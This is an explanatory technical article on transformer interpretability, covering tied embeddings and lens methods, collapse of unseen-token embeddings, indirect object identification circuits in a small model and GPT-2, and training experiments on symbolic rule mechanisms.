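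Even in a tied model, a token's input vector is not quite the same as the vector that predicts only that token at the output. In the tied example, the input vector for "Obama" is (0.6, 0.8), which also gives "Barack" a score of 0.6. The vector that gives "Obama" a score of 1 and "Barack" a score of 0 is (0, 1.25). The two vectors would match for every token only if W_EᵀW_E were the identity matrix, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. In *Rethinking Weight Tying*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch can grow during training and make logit-lens readings harder to compare across layers.

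Their remedy builds both matrices from a shared matrix Z with orthonormal columns and an invertible matrix T:

W_E = Z T⁻¹ and W_U = T Zᵀ

With this remedy, W_U W_E is exactly the identity, so decoding undoes encoding. In models of 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this made continued pretraining more stable but could hinder training from scratch. The experiments addressed three questions, which did not include whether lens readings become more accurate. The remedy also does not solve the "Barack" and "Obama" problem, because the direct path becomes W_E W_U = Z Zᵀ, which is still symmetric.

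### What the shared matrix learns

These derivations suggest that early layers should be easier to read as predictions in a tied model, because the model starts and finishes in the same coordinates. Lopardo and colleagues tested this on three pairs of pretrained models.

The researchers first asked whether a tied matrix is more like the input matrix or the output matrix of a comparable untied model. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the raw cosine similarities were close to zero. They therefore fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then measured the average cosine similarity between each token's two vectors.

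| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B, tied and untied versions | GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) |
|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the shared matrix looks more like an output matrix. A second measure, the proportion of a token's nearest neighbours that two matrices have in common, gives the same result for OLMo (73% with the output matrix, 50% with the input matrix) and for Qwen3 (71% and 37%). For GPT-Neo and Pythia the difference is small (41% and 37%). Pythia's own input and output matrices have 61% of neighbours in common, so in that pair the differences between the two models seem to matter more than whether a matrix is used for input or output.

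Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias to the updates the matrix receives in training. The output side connects directly to the prediction error, and every prediction adjusts the score of every token in the vocabulary. The input side only gets updates for tokens that appear in the text, and those updates pass back through all the layers first. After 20,000 training steps in the untied OLMo model, the output matrix's cosine similarity to its starting values had fallen to 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. In a tied OLMo-1B that they trained from scratch, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient (the signal that determines each update) during the first 1,000 steps.

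They then multiplied the input side's gradient by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction but small. At the original ratio of 70 to 30 in favor of the output side, a factor of five should have made the input side more than twice as strong, but the shared matrix remained much closer to an output matrix. The balance of gradients therefore has some causal effect, but this experiment doesn't show that it explains most of the bias. The intervention also didn't consistently improve benchmark results, and the model became slightly worse at predicting text.

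The tuned lens results are more surprising. Lopardo and colleagues trained lenses on each model for the same number of steps and measured how far the readings were from the model's final prediction. At the input layer, the difference was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo and 7.0 for the untied one. The gap between the two models narrowed over the following layers. The input-layer gaps were much larger in the other two pairs, at about 17 bits for GPT-Neo against 7 for Pythia, and about 25 for Qwen3-4B against 12 for the untied Qwen3-8B.

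Those larger figures are suspicious. A lens that gave every token the same probability would differ from the final prediction by at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo (50,257 tokens) and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3 (roughly 152,000 tokens). The lenses for the two tied models differed by more than that, so they had probably not finished training. The OLMo gap of about 2 bits is more believable.

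The OLMo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing embeddings either. The two versions have the same architecture, but their training data came from different versions of the Dolma dataset, which could explain some of the gap. GPT-Neo and Pythia share a training dataset but differ in other ways, and the Qwen3 models differ in size. Each comparison also uses only one training run per model. The evidence is stronger because the three comparisons have different flaws but give results in the same direction.

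The result complicates the view that tying makes early layers readable. At the start of a tied model, the logit lens can return a clear token, but it is usually the current token, not a prediction of the next one. Lopardo and colleagues measured closeness to the final prediction, and by that standard the early layers of the tied models were harder to read. The symmetry of the direct path can't explain this by itself, because the tuned lens inserts a learned matrix between the embedding and the unembedding, which can make that path asymmetric. They attribute the difference to early layers having to work with vectors shaped for output. They also concede that later layers may compensate, in which case the gap might have little effect on the model.

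### Symbols that never appear in training

To check whether a small model has learned a general procedure for a symbolic task, a researcher may test it on symbols it never saw in training. If the model fails, the cause may be the embedding matrix rather than a circuit that only works for familiar symbols.

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained 10-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on propositional logic. A problem might give the rule "If A then B" and the fact "A", and ask whether B is true. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers kept 100 tokens out of training and used them as variable names in some tests. The models did well with familiar names, but those with the standard design failed when even one name was new. They had learned never to write an unseen token, so their reasoning skipped the new name or replaced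 it with a familiar one.

A second problem appeared when all the names were new. During training, the vectors of the unseen tokens had collapsed to nearly the same direction, so the model could hardly tell the variables apart. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training only ever pushes its score down, and it pushes down all the unseen tokens in much the same way. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights a little at each step, also shrinks the remaining differences between their vectors. Lazić and colleagues proved a bound for one step of gradient descent:

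new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r the greatest length of the model's final vector, and p the highest probability the model gives to either unseen token on the training examples. Once r²p is below λ, the distance shrinks at every step. For example, with ηλ at 0.0001 and p close to zero, it would halve in about 6,900 steps. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used the AdamW optimizer. There, the unseen vectors became strongly correlated even without weight decay, when the bound does not guarantee any shrinking, so the shared push is probably part of the cause.

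Tying the embeddings should make the collapse more harmful. With separate matrices, prediction errors would never update the input vectors of unseen tokens, so those vectors would keep their random starting directions. The model could still tell the symbols apart as inputs, even if it struggled to output them. With a shared matrix, the collapse impairs both abilities. Lazić and colleagues also say that sharing makes the problem worse, but they didn't test untied models for comparison.

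One remedy, called copy attention, adds the embeddings of attended tokens directly to the final vector. This is equivalent to a copying head whose OV map is fixed at the identity, and it relies on the tied unembedding to turn an embedding back into the same token. With 9,600 different symbols in training, it worked when one name was new but failed when every name was new. Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values, which are nearly orthogonal, let the models generalize to new symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked under some conditions.

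The success of freezing suggests that the standard model was capable of learning the procedure and failed for another reason. A researcher who finds that a small tied model fails on new symbols should therefore try frozen embeddings before concluding that its circuit works only for particular symbols. Freezing isn't a practical fix for language models, because it made small transformers considerably worse at predicting natural text.

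Large models show a weaker version of the collapse. Gemma 3 shares its input and output embeddings and reserves 99 unused tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the vectors of these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. At 27 billion parameters, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as variable names, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. The collapse may have slowed learning with the unused tokens, but letters and adjectives also had the advantage of meanings learned in pretraining. In practice, most symbols given to a pretrained model consist of tokens that appeared in its training data, so the small model's failure on new symbols may not apply to large models.

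### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens was first shown to work on GPT-2, whose input and output embeddings are tied. In the comments on *interpreting gpt*, the 2020 post that introduced the lens, one participant described the model as trading off keeping the current token against producing the next one. Tying makes this description nearly literal, since the current token and the prediction use the same set of vectors. In informal tests on GPT-2, a token's raw embedding almost always decoded to that same token, which fits this description.

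Tying alone does not explain why the lens works on GPT-2, because the lens broke down on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which Lopardo and colleagues also list as tied. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes GPT-Neo as untied, but Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation gives tying as the default setting.

The failure may be partly because all of GPT-Neo's embeddings share a large vector. If each embedding is e_t = c + d_t, where c is the shared vector, then the score e_s · e_t includes the term c · d_t, which depends only on the candidate token t. If c is large, the same few tokens score highest whatever the current token is. In informal tests with GPT-Neo's raw embeddings, the token with the longest vector always scored highest, and subtracting the average embedding fixed this.

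The failures on BLOOM and OPT 125M look different because the lens often returned the input token. A tied model would produce this result if its early layers left most of the current token's embedding in place. The lens would then accurately show what the model had kept from its input, but it would give no information about the model's prediction.

Belrose and colleagues identified further causes unrelated to the embedding matrix. The outputs of the layers that the logit lens skips may be far from zero on average, and the model may depend on that average. A few dimensions can also have extremely large values at some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such dimensions. Even without these dimensions, the way the vectors varied changed gradually from layer to layer. Keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens only partly helped with GPT-Neo. Tying the embeddings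 can't prevent these problems, because they arise in the layers between the input and output embeddings.

The tuned lens corrects for these problems. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw logit lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, while the tuned lens, which is a learned linear lens, reached 0.30 to 0.36. On a task that involved completing a pattern with the opposite word, the raw lens showed the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it starting six layers earlier. Two researchers could therefore disagree about where a circuit starts because they used different lenses, which matters when they compare its position in two models.

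Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on features that the model uses. Removing the residual stream directions with the most influence on the lens tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is better evidence that the lens tracks such features than a readable token is, although it tests the lens in general and not any particular reading.

The learned translation also has drawbacks. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does, because it is trained to match the final output. If a vector at some layer contains "capital" and "France" but not yet "Paris", a translation might still turn it into "Paris". The two lenses can also give conflicting results for the same layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top early predictions were mostly very common tokens under the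 tuned lens and mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most common under the logit lens. The paper treats the logit lens as unreliable here. But common tokens are also the safest guess when a vector contains little information about the next word, so a lens trained to match the final output could favour them even if the model's early layers do not.

### Which models tie their embeddings

The table combines what Lopardo and colleagues, Lazić and colleagues, *Kronecker Embeddings* and, for GPT-3, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* list.

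| Model family | Input and output matrices |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Tied |
| GPT-3 | Separate |
| GPT-Neo | Tied at the smaller sizes |
| Pythia | Separate at every size |
| OLMo-1B | Tied in the February 2024 version, separate in the July 2024 version |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | Separate at every size |
| Qwen3 | Tied up to 4 billion parameters, separate from 8 billion |
| Llama | Tied in the small Llama 3.2 models, separate in Llama 3 |
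| Gemma 3 | Tied from 1 to 27 billion parameters |
| SmolLM2 | Tied |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Separate |

Small models share their input and output embeddings more often than large ones, but Gemma 3 shares them even at 27 billion parameters, so a researcher has to check each model.

Tying also affects much of the circuit research on pretrained models, because much of it uses GPT-2 Small, which is tied. If a researcher finds a copying circuit in a small tied model and then in GPT-2 Small, the match shows that the circuit can also form with more layers, a larger vocabulary and natural text. It doesn't show whether the circuit depends on sharing the matrix, because both models share it. Circuit comparisons across the Pythia models, discussed later, use only untied models. A more direct test would be to train tied and untied versions of the same small model on the same data, each from several random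 starting points. This takes a lot of compute for a model with a billion parameters, which is why Lopardo and colleagues had only one run of each, but little for a model with two layers.

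## How a two-head model and GPT-2 identify the indirect object

Suppose a sentence starts with "When John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". Most readers would complete it with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). "Mary" is the indirect object, and "John", who appears twice, is the subject. Researchers have studied IOI closely in a small transformer with two attention heads that was trained on the task, and in GPT-2 Small, where they found a circuit of 26 heads.

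### Sixty sequences and two heads

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025, revised 2026) trained small transformers on a version of the task without English sentences. Each sequence has six tokens: a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, a middle marker and the answer. After "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". After "John Mary Mary", it is "John". Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name can be repeated, so there are 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, so the model's accuracy was measured only on sequences it had trained on and doesn't show how it would handle new names or a different format.

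The models have no MLPs and no normalization. Their residual stream has eight dimensions, which is enough to give each of the eight tokens in the vocabulary its own axis but leaves none for position.

A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 50%. It attended about equally to the first two names and copied both. With two heads, each half as wide, the model was always right.

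The fixed format allows a simple solution. One head can attend to the first two names and add 1 to the score of each, while the other attends to the third name and subtracts 1 from its score. After "John Mary John", "Mary" scores 1, "John" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the four absent names score 0. Neither head has to detect that a name is repeated. A single head can't add to a name's score from one position and subtract from it at another, because attention weights are never negative and a head applies the same OV matrix at every position. This is probably why the one-head model failed.

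### Adding and subtracting names

The trained model does something similar, but not identical. Adhikari took each head's output at the middle marker and measured how far it pointed towards the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The first head's output was closest to the sum and the second head's to the difference. If the first head writes a(correct + incorrect) and the second writes b(correct − incorrect), the scores are

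score(correct) = a + b

score(incorrect) = a − b

The two names' scores differ by 2b, so only the second head separates them. The first head raises both above the four absent names. Adhikari describes the incorrect name as cancelling out, but its score is exactly 0 only when a equals b. In this idealized version, the second head could solve the task alone, because with a = 0 the correct name would score b, the absent names 0 and the incorrect name −b. The real outputs fit this version less exactly, since the second head also writes partly along the sum.

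This arithmetic assumes that the name vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, and that each name has the same input and output vector. Adhikari writes W_E and W_U as separate matrices and doesn't state that they are tied. If the measured directions come from W_U, each projection onto a name is that head's exact contribution to the name's score, because the model has no normalization. If they come from W_E in an untied model, a head could write the input vector for "Mary" without raising the score of "Mary", as the copying example in the previous section showed. Adhikari cites the logit lens for this step, which suggests that the directions come from W_U.

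Unequal lengths would also make the two roles harder to separate. The dot product of (correct + incorrect) and (correct − incorrect) is the squared length of the correct name's vector minus that of the incorrect name's. If the squared lengths are 1.5 and 1, a head that writes only the sum will still have a dot product of 0.5 with the difference.

Adhikari also examined the eigenvalues of each head's matrices, using a summary score that runs from 1 (all positive) to −1 (all negative).

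| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| QK: largest negative eigenvalue | about −5.2 | about −17.5 |
| QK: summary score | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| OV: summary score | 1 | 0.55 |

The OV score of 1 fits a head that copies whatever it attends to. The second head's score of 0.55 is weaker evidence for subtraction, because by this measure the head still copies more than it inverts. Adhikari interprets the large negative QK eigenvalue as strong suppression, but eigenvalues describe how much a vector attends to itself, and the relevant attention here is from the middle marker to the names. The projections are better evidence for the two heads' roles.

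### Where the second head looks

To see how much the heads depend on position, Adhikari replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six. The first head still attended to the first two names, and the second mostly to the third, as in the simple solution above. But with the real names, the second head seemed to attend to the third name and to whichever earlier name differed from it. Adhikari concluded that this head is mainly responsible for finding the right tokens.

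A head in a one-layer model can't selectively attend to the name that isn't repeated. Its query comes from the middle marker, which is the same in every sequence, and each key depends only on one token and its position. So for a given pair of names in the first two positions, the ratio of attention between them is the same whichever name comes third.

The reported pattern can still appear in an average. Suppose the head simply prefers "John", with an unnormalized weight of 9 against 1 for "Mary", and triples the weight of any name in third position. Leaving out the markers, its attention is:

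| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Mary John John | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

On average, the unrepeated name gets more attention than the earlier copy of the repeated one, even though all the head does in both sequences is favour "John" over "Mary" by 9 to 1 in the first two positions. Including the other format in the average gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, close to the quarter, quarter and half that Adhikari reports. The trained head may not work this way, but the average maps can't show that it detects repetition.

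Adhikari also trained the two-head model without position embeddings. Its accuracy fell to about 70%, which is better than guessing between the two names, but it needed position embeddings to be reliable.

### What changes with a second layer

Another version, with two layers of one head each, also solved the task. Each head was as wide as the whole residual stream, so the model could have used the parallel solution by giving each head half of the stream. To test whether the second head used the first head's output instead, Adhikari subtracted that output from the input to the second head's queries, values or keys.

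| Input from which the first head's output was missing | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | about 93% |
| Keys | about 27% |

The second head therefore depends on the first mainly through its queries and values. This fits the original abstract, which describes query-value interactions, but not the revised abstract, which changes them to query-key interactions.

The drops in accuracy don't measure how much information each route carries. If an ablation only removed the information about which name to choose, the model would guess and be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the ablation made the model choose the wrong name almost every time. One possible cause is that the second head received inputs unlike any in training.

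### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small was not specially trained on IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 100,000 English sentences built from 15 templates, 100 first names and lists of places and objects. The model gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words such as "the" could also come next. Accuracy on this task therefore depends on the scoring method. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small, which is comparable with 99.3% only if it was also measured by comparing just the two names.

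Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only selected later components. This separates a head's direct effect on those components from its effect through other heads. They found seven classes of head:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
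| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark each token with the one before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
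| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names when the main name movers are missing |

In the example sentence, the duplicate token and induction heads at the second "John" record where the first "John" was. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this record through their values. They change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy what they attend to.

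To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer and passed it through a name mover's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Because the input had already passed through the first layer, the result doesn't come directly from the embedding matrix, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

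The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it was. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences with different names or a different order. With S_pos equal to 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and S_tok defined the same way for the name (0 for an unrelated name), the lead of the indirect object was roughly

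lead ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

Reversing only the position signal makes the model prefer "John". Putting extra text before the sentence didn't change the result, so the signal seems to depend on the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than their absolute positions. Unlike GPT-2, the two-head model can rely on "John" always being third.

The circuit passed only some of its tests. It kept 87% of the full model's lead when Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages, and every head in it made a difference of at least 1% in some test. But removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model didn't always affect both equally. In the worst case their search found, the two leads ended up 3.09 apart, so other parts of GPT-2 also contribute. Removing all three name movers lowered the full model's lead by only 5%, an example of self-repair.

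The account also covers little besides attention. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all the later ones together made it fail. Wang and colleagues didn't work out what those layers contribute.

### Why the circuits differ

The small model corrects its answer at the output, by subtracting the wrong name's score. GPT-2 Small mostly corrects it earlier, by changing where the name movers attend. Its negative name movers lower the right answer's score, so despite their apparent similarity to the small model's subtracting head, they don't play the same role.

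At least four differences between the models could explain this.

A one-layer model can't run GPT-2's circuit, which relies on composition. The two-layer model, trained on the same 60 sequences, used composition through queries and values. In GPT-2, the duplicate token heads affect the name movers through the same two routes. The two-layer model could have used the parallel solution instead, so this is some evidence that extra depth changes the mechanism. But its heads were also twice as wide. The experiment also doesn't show why GPT-2 uses so many heads.

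Subtracting the third name works only in a rigid format, where the subject always reappears in the same position. In English that position varies, so a model needs some way to find the repeated name. A small model trained on varied sentences might need this too.

GPT-2 learned from text in which names have many roles and the next word often isn't a name. Predicting such text may require a more cautious mechanism. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers hedge the prediction to avoid a high loss when the model is wrong.

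**Many tasks.** Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be overly complex because the model has to learn many tasks at once. Several of the heads have other uses, which fits this suggestion. For example, even on random tokens, GPT-2's two previous token heads attend to the previous token. But training on natural text would also favor such general-purpose heads, so this evidence doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

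Training methods may matter too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the eight backup heads, almost a third of the circuit, exist because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training.

The two-head model and GPT-2 differ in all these conditions, so comparing them can't show which condition matters. Comparing two models that differ in only one condition would not be enough either, because the number of heads involved can vary with the random seed alone. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ten training runs of Pythia 160M, differing only in seed, needed one, two, three or five heads to carry the IOI answer. To isolate the effect of the rigid format, for example, researchers would have to train the same small architecture on fixed and varied sentences, with several seeds for each.

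### Changing the English sentence

In GPT-2, researchers can at least change the sentence without changing the model. Wang and colleagues described the circuit's algorithm as listing the names, removing any that appear twice and outputting the one that remains. This algorithm should fail if the indirect object, "Mary", also appears twice, because it would remove both names. When they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. But even with the indirect object repeated, the model still preferred the correct name about three quarters of the time, which the algorithm doesn't explain.

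Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this by inserting "Mary was happy", and then also "Mary sat on a bench", before the last sentence. The table gives the average lead of "Mary" over "John". They built the extended circuit later.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
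|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. With three mentions, the circuit's lead was 2.59 times the model's, a ratio used here as the measure of faithfulness. The circuit includes only the path from the second "John" into the duplicate token heads, and the test replaces the paths from all other tokens with averages. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so it always suppresses "John", which favors the correct answer, "Mary".

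Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads. They had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The extended circuits followed the full model's decline and recovered 77% and 78% of its lead, respectively.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 reuses the same components. But the three-step algorithm fails on these sentences because it has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. GPT-2 did better when the indirect object came first, and one previous token head attended mainly to whichever name came first, which may be part of how the model chooses. A circuit diagram can therefore apply to new sentences even when the description of what the circuit computes doesn't.

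The circuit can also fail when the templates are unchanged. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) combined 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 sources of replacement values and compared the circuit's full output distribution with the model's for all million pairs. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. The sentence in that case described Sean giving a basketball to someone. GPT-2's top prediction was "Tiffany", the correct name, while the circuit's was "them".

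They suspected that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, since six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. That list alone is weak evidence, because four of the six are the same sentence with different replacement values. The test was also harsher than the original because it used values from individual sentences instead of averages, allowed the place and object to change, and counted every token in the vocabulary. Keeping the place and object the same lowered the average divergence, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The original 87% was an average over many sentences, so it can hide failures like these.

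An average can also hide more than one mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that a model completed correctly. Working backward from the output, they looked for the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop a head from attending where it did. They then repeated this for the heads that made those contributions.

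In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the subject or the indirect object came first. In Pythia 160M, they grouped by surface wording instead, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) was active in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals that determined where it attended were very different, with a negative cosine similarity. When the indirect object came second, four heads marked it as something like the second item in a pair, and 9.9 used that mark to locate it. When the indirect object came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

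A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The grouping is better supported because it is based on which signals the heads used rather than on their labels. It is also relevant to the comparison with the two-head model, whose two sequence formats correspond to the same two name orders. A researcher looking for the small model's circuit in GPT-2 may need to look separately for each order.

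### Predicting errors in GPT-2 Medium

A harder test of transfer is to use one model's circuit to predict what will happen in another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) did this with GPT-2 Medium. It first repeated the IOI analysis and found the same kinds of heads doing the same main steps.

GPT-2 Medium's negative mover head works differently. It attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score, which helps the model instead of hurting it. By the paper's measure, it was the most important head for separating the two names. It resembles the two-head model's subtracting head much more than any head in GPT-2 Small does. This doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium runs the two-head model's circuit, since GPT-2 Medium also has the inhibition and name mover heads. But whether the two-head solution resembles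 GPT-2's depends partly on which GPT-2 model a researcher examines.

They then studied a different task, Colored Objects. After one worked example, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Using path patching, they found that 25 of 32 important heads (78%) were the same as for IOI. By comparison, a circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components, seven attention heads and nine MLP layers, and shared only four of the heads with the two tasks.

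The main difference was in the inhibition heads. On IOI they steered the mover heads away from the wrong name, but on Colored Objects they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. If the rest of the IOI circuit was intact, pointing these heads at the two wrong colours should make the mover heads choose the right one. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide attention equally between the wrong colours.

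| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The changes introduced no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so this isn't a practical way to fix the model. Accuracy alone is weak evidence for the circuit, because the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Making it attend to wrong answers would improve accuracy even if no other part of the circuit were involved.

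The response of the mover heads is better evidence. After the change, their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers had not altered these heads directly, and the heads responded as the GPT-2 Small circuit predicted. This is stronger evidence of transfer than similar-looking heads in both models. But the transfer is a shorter step than the one from the two-head model to GPT-2, because both models here belong to the same family and learned from natural text.

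The two tasks overlapped less in the larger GPT-2 models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even in GPT-2 XL, four of the top IOI heads also acted as movers on Colored Objects, although they weren't among the most important heads for that task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more routes to the same result, so similar tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

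## Training experiments that vary data diversity and connection sparsity

Researchers can find out which differences between the two-head model and GPT-2 Small matter by training models under different conditions and checking which mechanism appears. Two 2026 studies varied the training data. Other researchers forced most of the network's weights or neurons to zero to make its circuits easier to read.

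### Inferring a rule from one example

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch to continue a pattern. The input is a three-token example followed by two new tokens, and the model has to predict the sixth token. The third token of the example repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB).

| Rule | Example | Query | Answer |
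|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dog cup dog | sun hat | sun |
| ABB | dog cup cup | sun hat | hat |

The words are only for illustration. Li and Webb drew four different symbols at random for each prompt, so in the basic task no single token reveals the rule.

The models had GPT-2 Small's configuration, including 12 layers and tied embeddings. Three heads in the first layer, called symbol abstraction heads, identified the rule. At the third token, they attended to whichever earlier token matched it, and their output depended mostly on the rule rather than the specific tokens. Li and Webb tested the heads by patching their outputs between prompts such as "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog". The third token is "dog" in both, so if patching at that position changes the answer, the heads must be passing on information about the rule.

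The model then has to apply the rule to "sun hat". At the last position, it stores the two query tokens in separate sets of directions. Li and Webb describe the next step as a rotation, in which the middle layers turn these directions according to the rule so that the unembedding can read the correct token. As part of the evidence, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on one rule and tested them on the other. In layers 0 to 4, the probes tracked each token's role, A or B, and from layer 7 on they tracked which token was the answer. This places the change in layers 5 and 6, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't show which components cause the change.

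### Replacing one rule with the other

Li and Webb also measured how far each model relied on a general representation of the rule. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call the two averages m_ABA and m_ABB. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector z at that position, in every layer at once, to

z − m_ABA + m_ABB

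and they made the reverse change on ABB prompts. If the model represents the rule in the same way for all tokens, "dog cup dog sun hat" should now produce "hat", although the input hasn't changed. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the model gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

| Condition varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
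| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 tokens |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are | 98% when none are |

The low rates have more than one cause. With 200 training examples, the models learned the examples but failed on new prompts, so there was no general mechanism to find. With 100 tokens and two rules, the models solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%.

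Li and Webb attribute this to a solution based on token statistics, but they did not trace its circuit. The number of possible examples could explain how it works. With 100 tokens and two rules, there are 19,800 possible three-token examples, so each appears about 100 times in two million training prompts. A model could learn what each example implies separately and still handle new combinations of example and query. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples, and at least 99% never appear in training, so the model has to compare the tokens.

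The comparison of two and ten rules is less controlled. Li and Webb used five-token examples such as ABCBA for the ten rules, so the length of the examples and the number of possible examples changed along with the number of rules.

The last row of the table concerns a more obvious shortcut. Suppose that "dog" only ever plays role A in training. Whenever "dog" is the third token, the rule must be ABA, and the model doesn't need to look at the first two tokens. Li and Webb varied the share of tokens restricted to one role. Ordinary accuracy stayed near its ceiling throughout, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%. When they reversed the roles at test time, models with 100 tokens and full bias failed, while models with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. (These experiments used vocabularies of 100 to 20,000 tokens, so the 98% may not be comparable with the 5% above.)

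### Training time, size and architecture

Li and Webb measured these flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. Two researchers could therefore find different mechanisms in the same model if they stopped training at different times.

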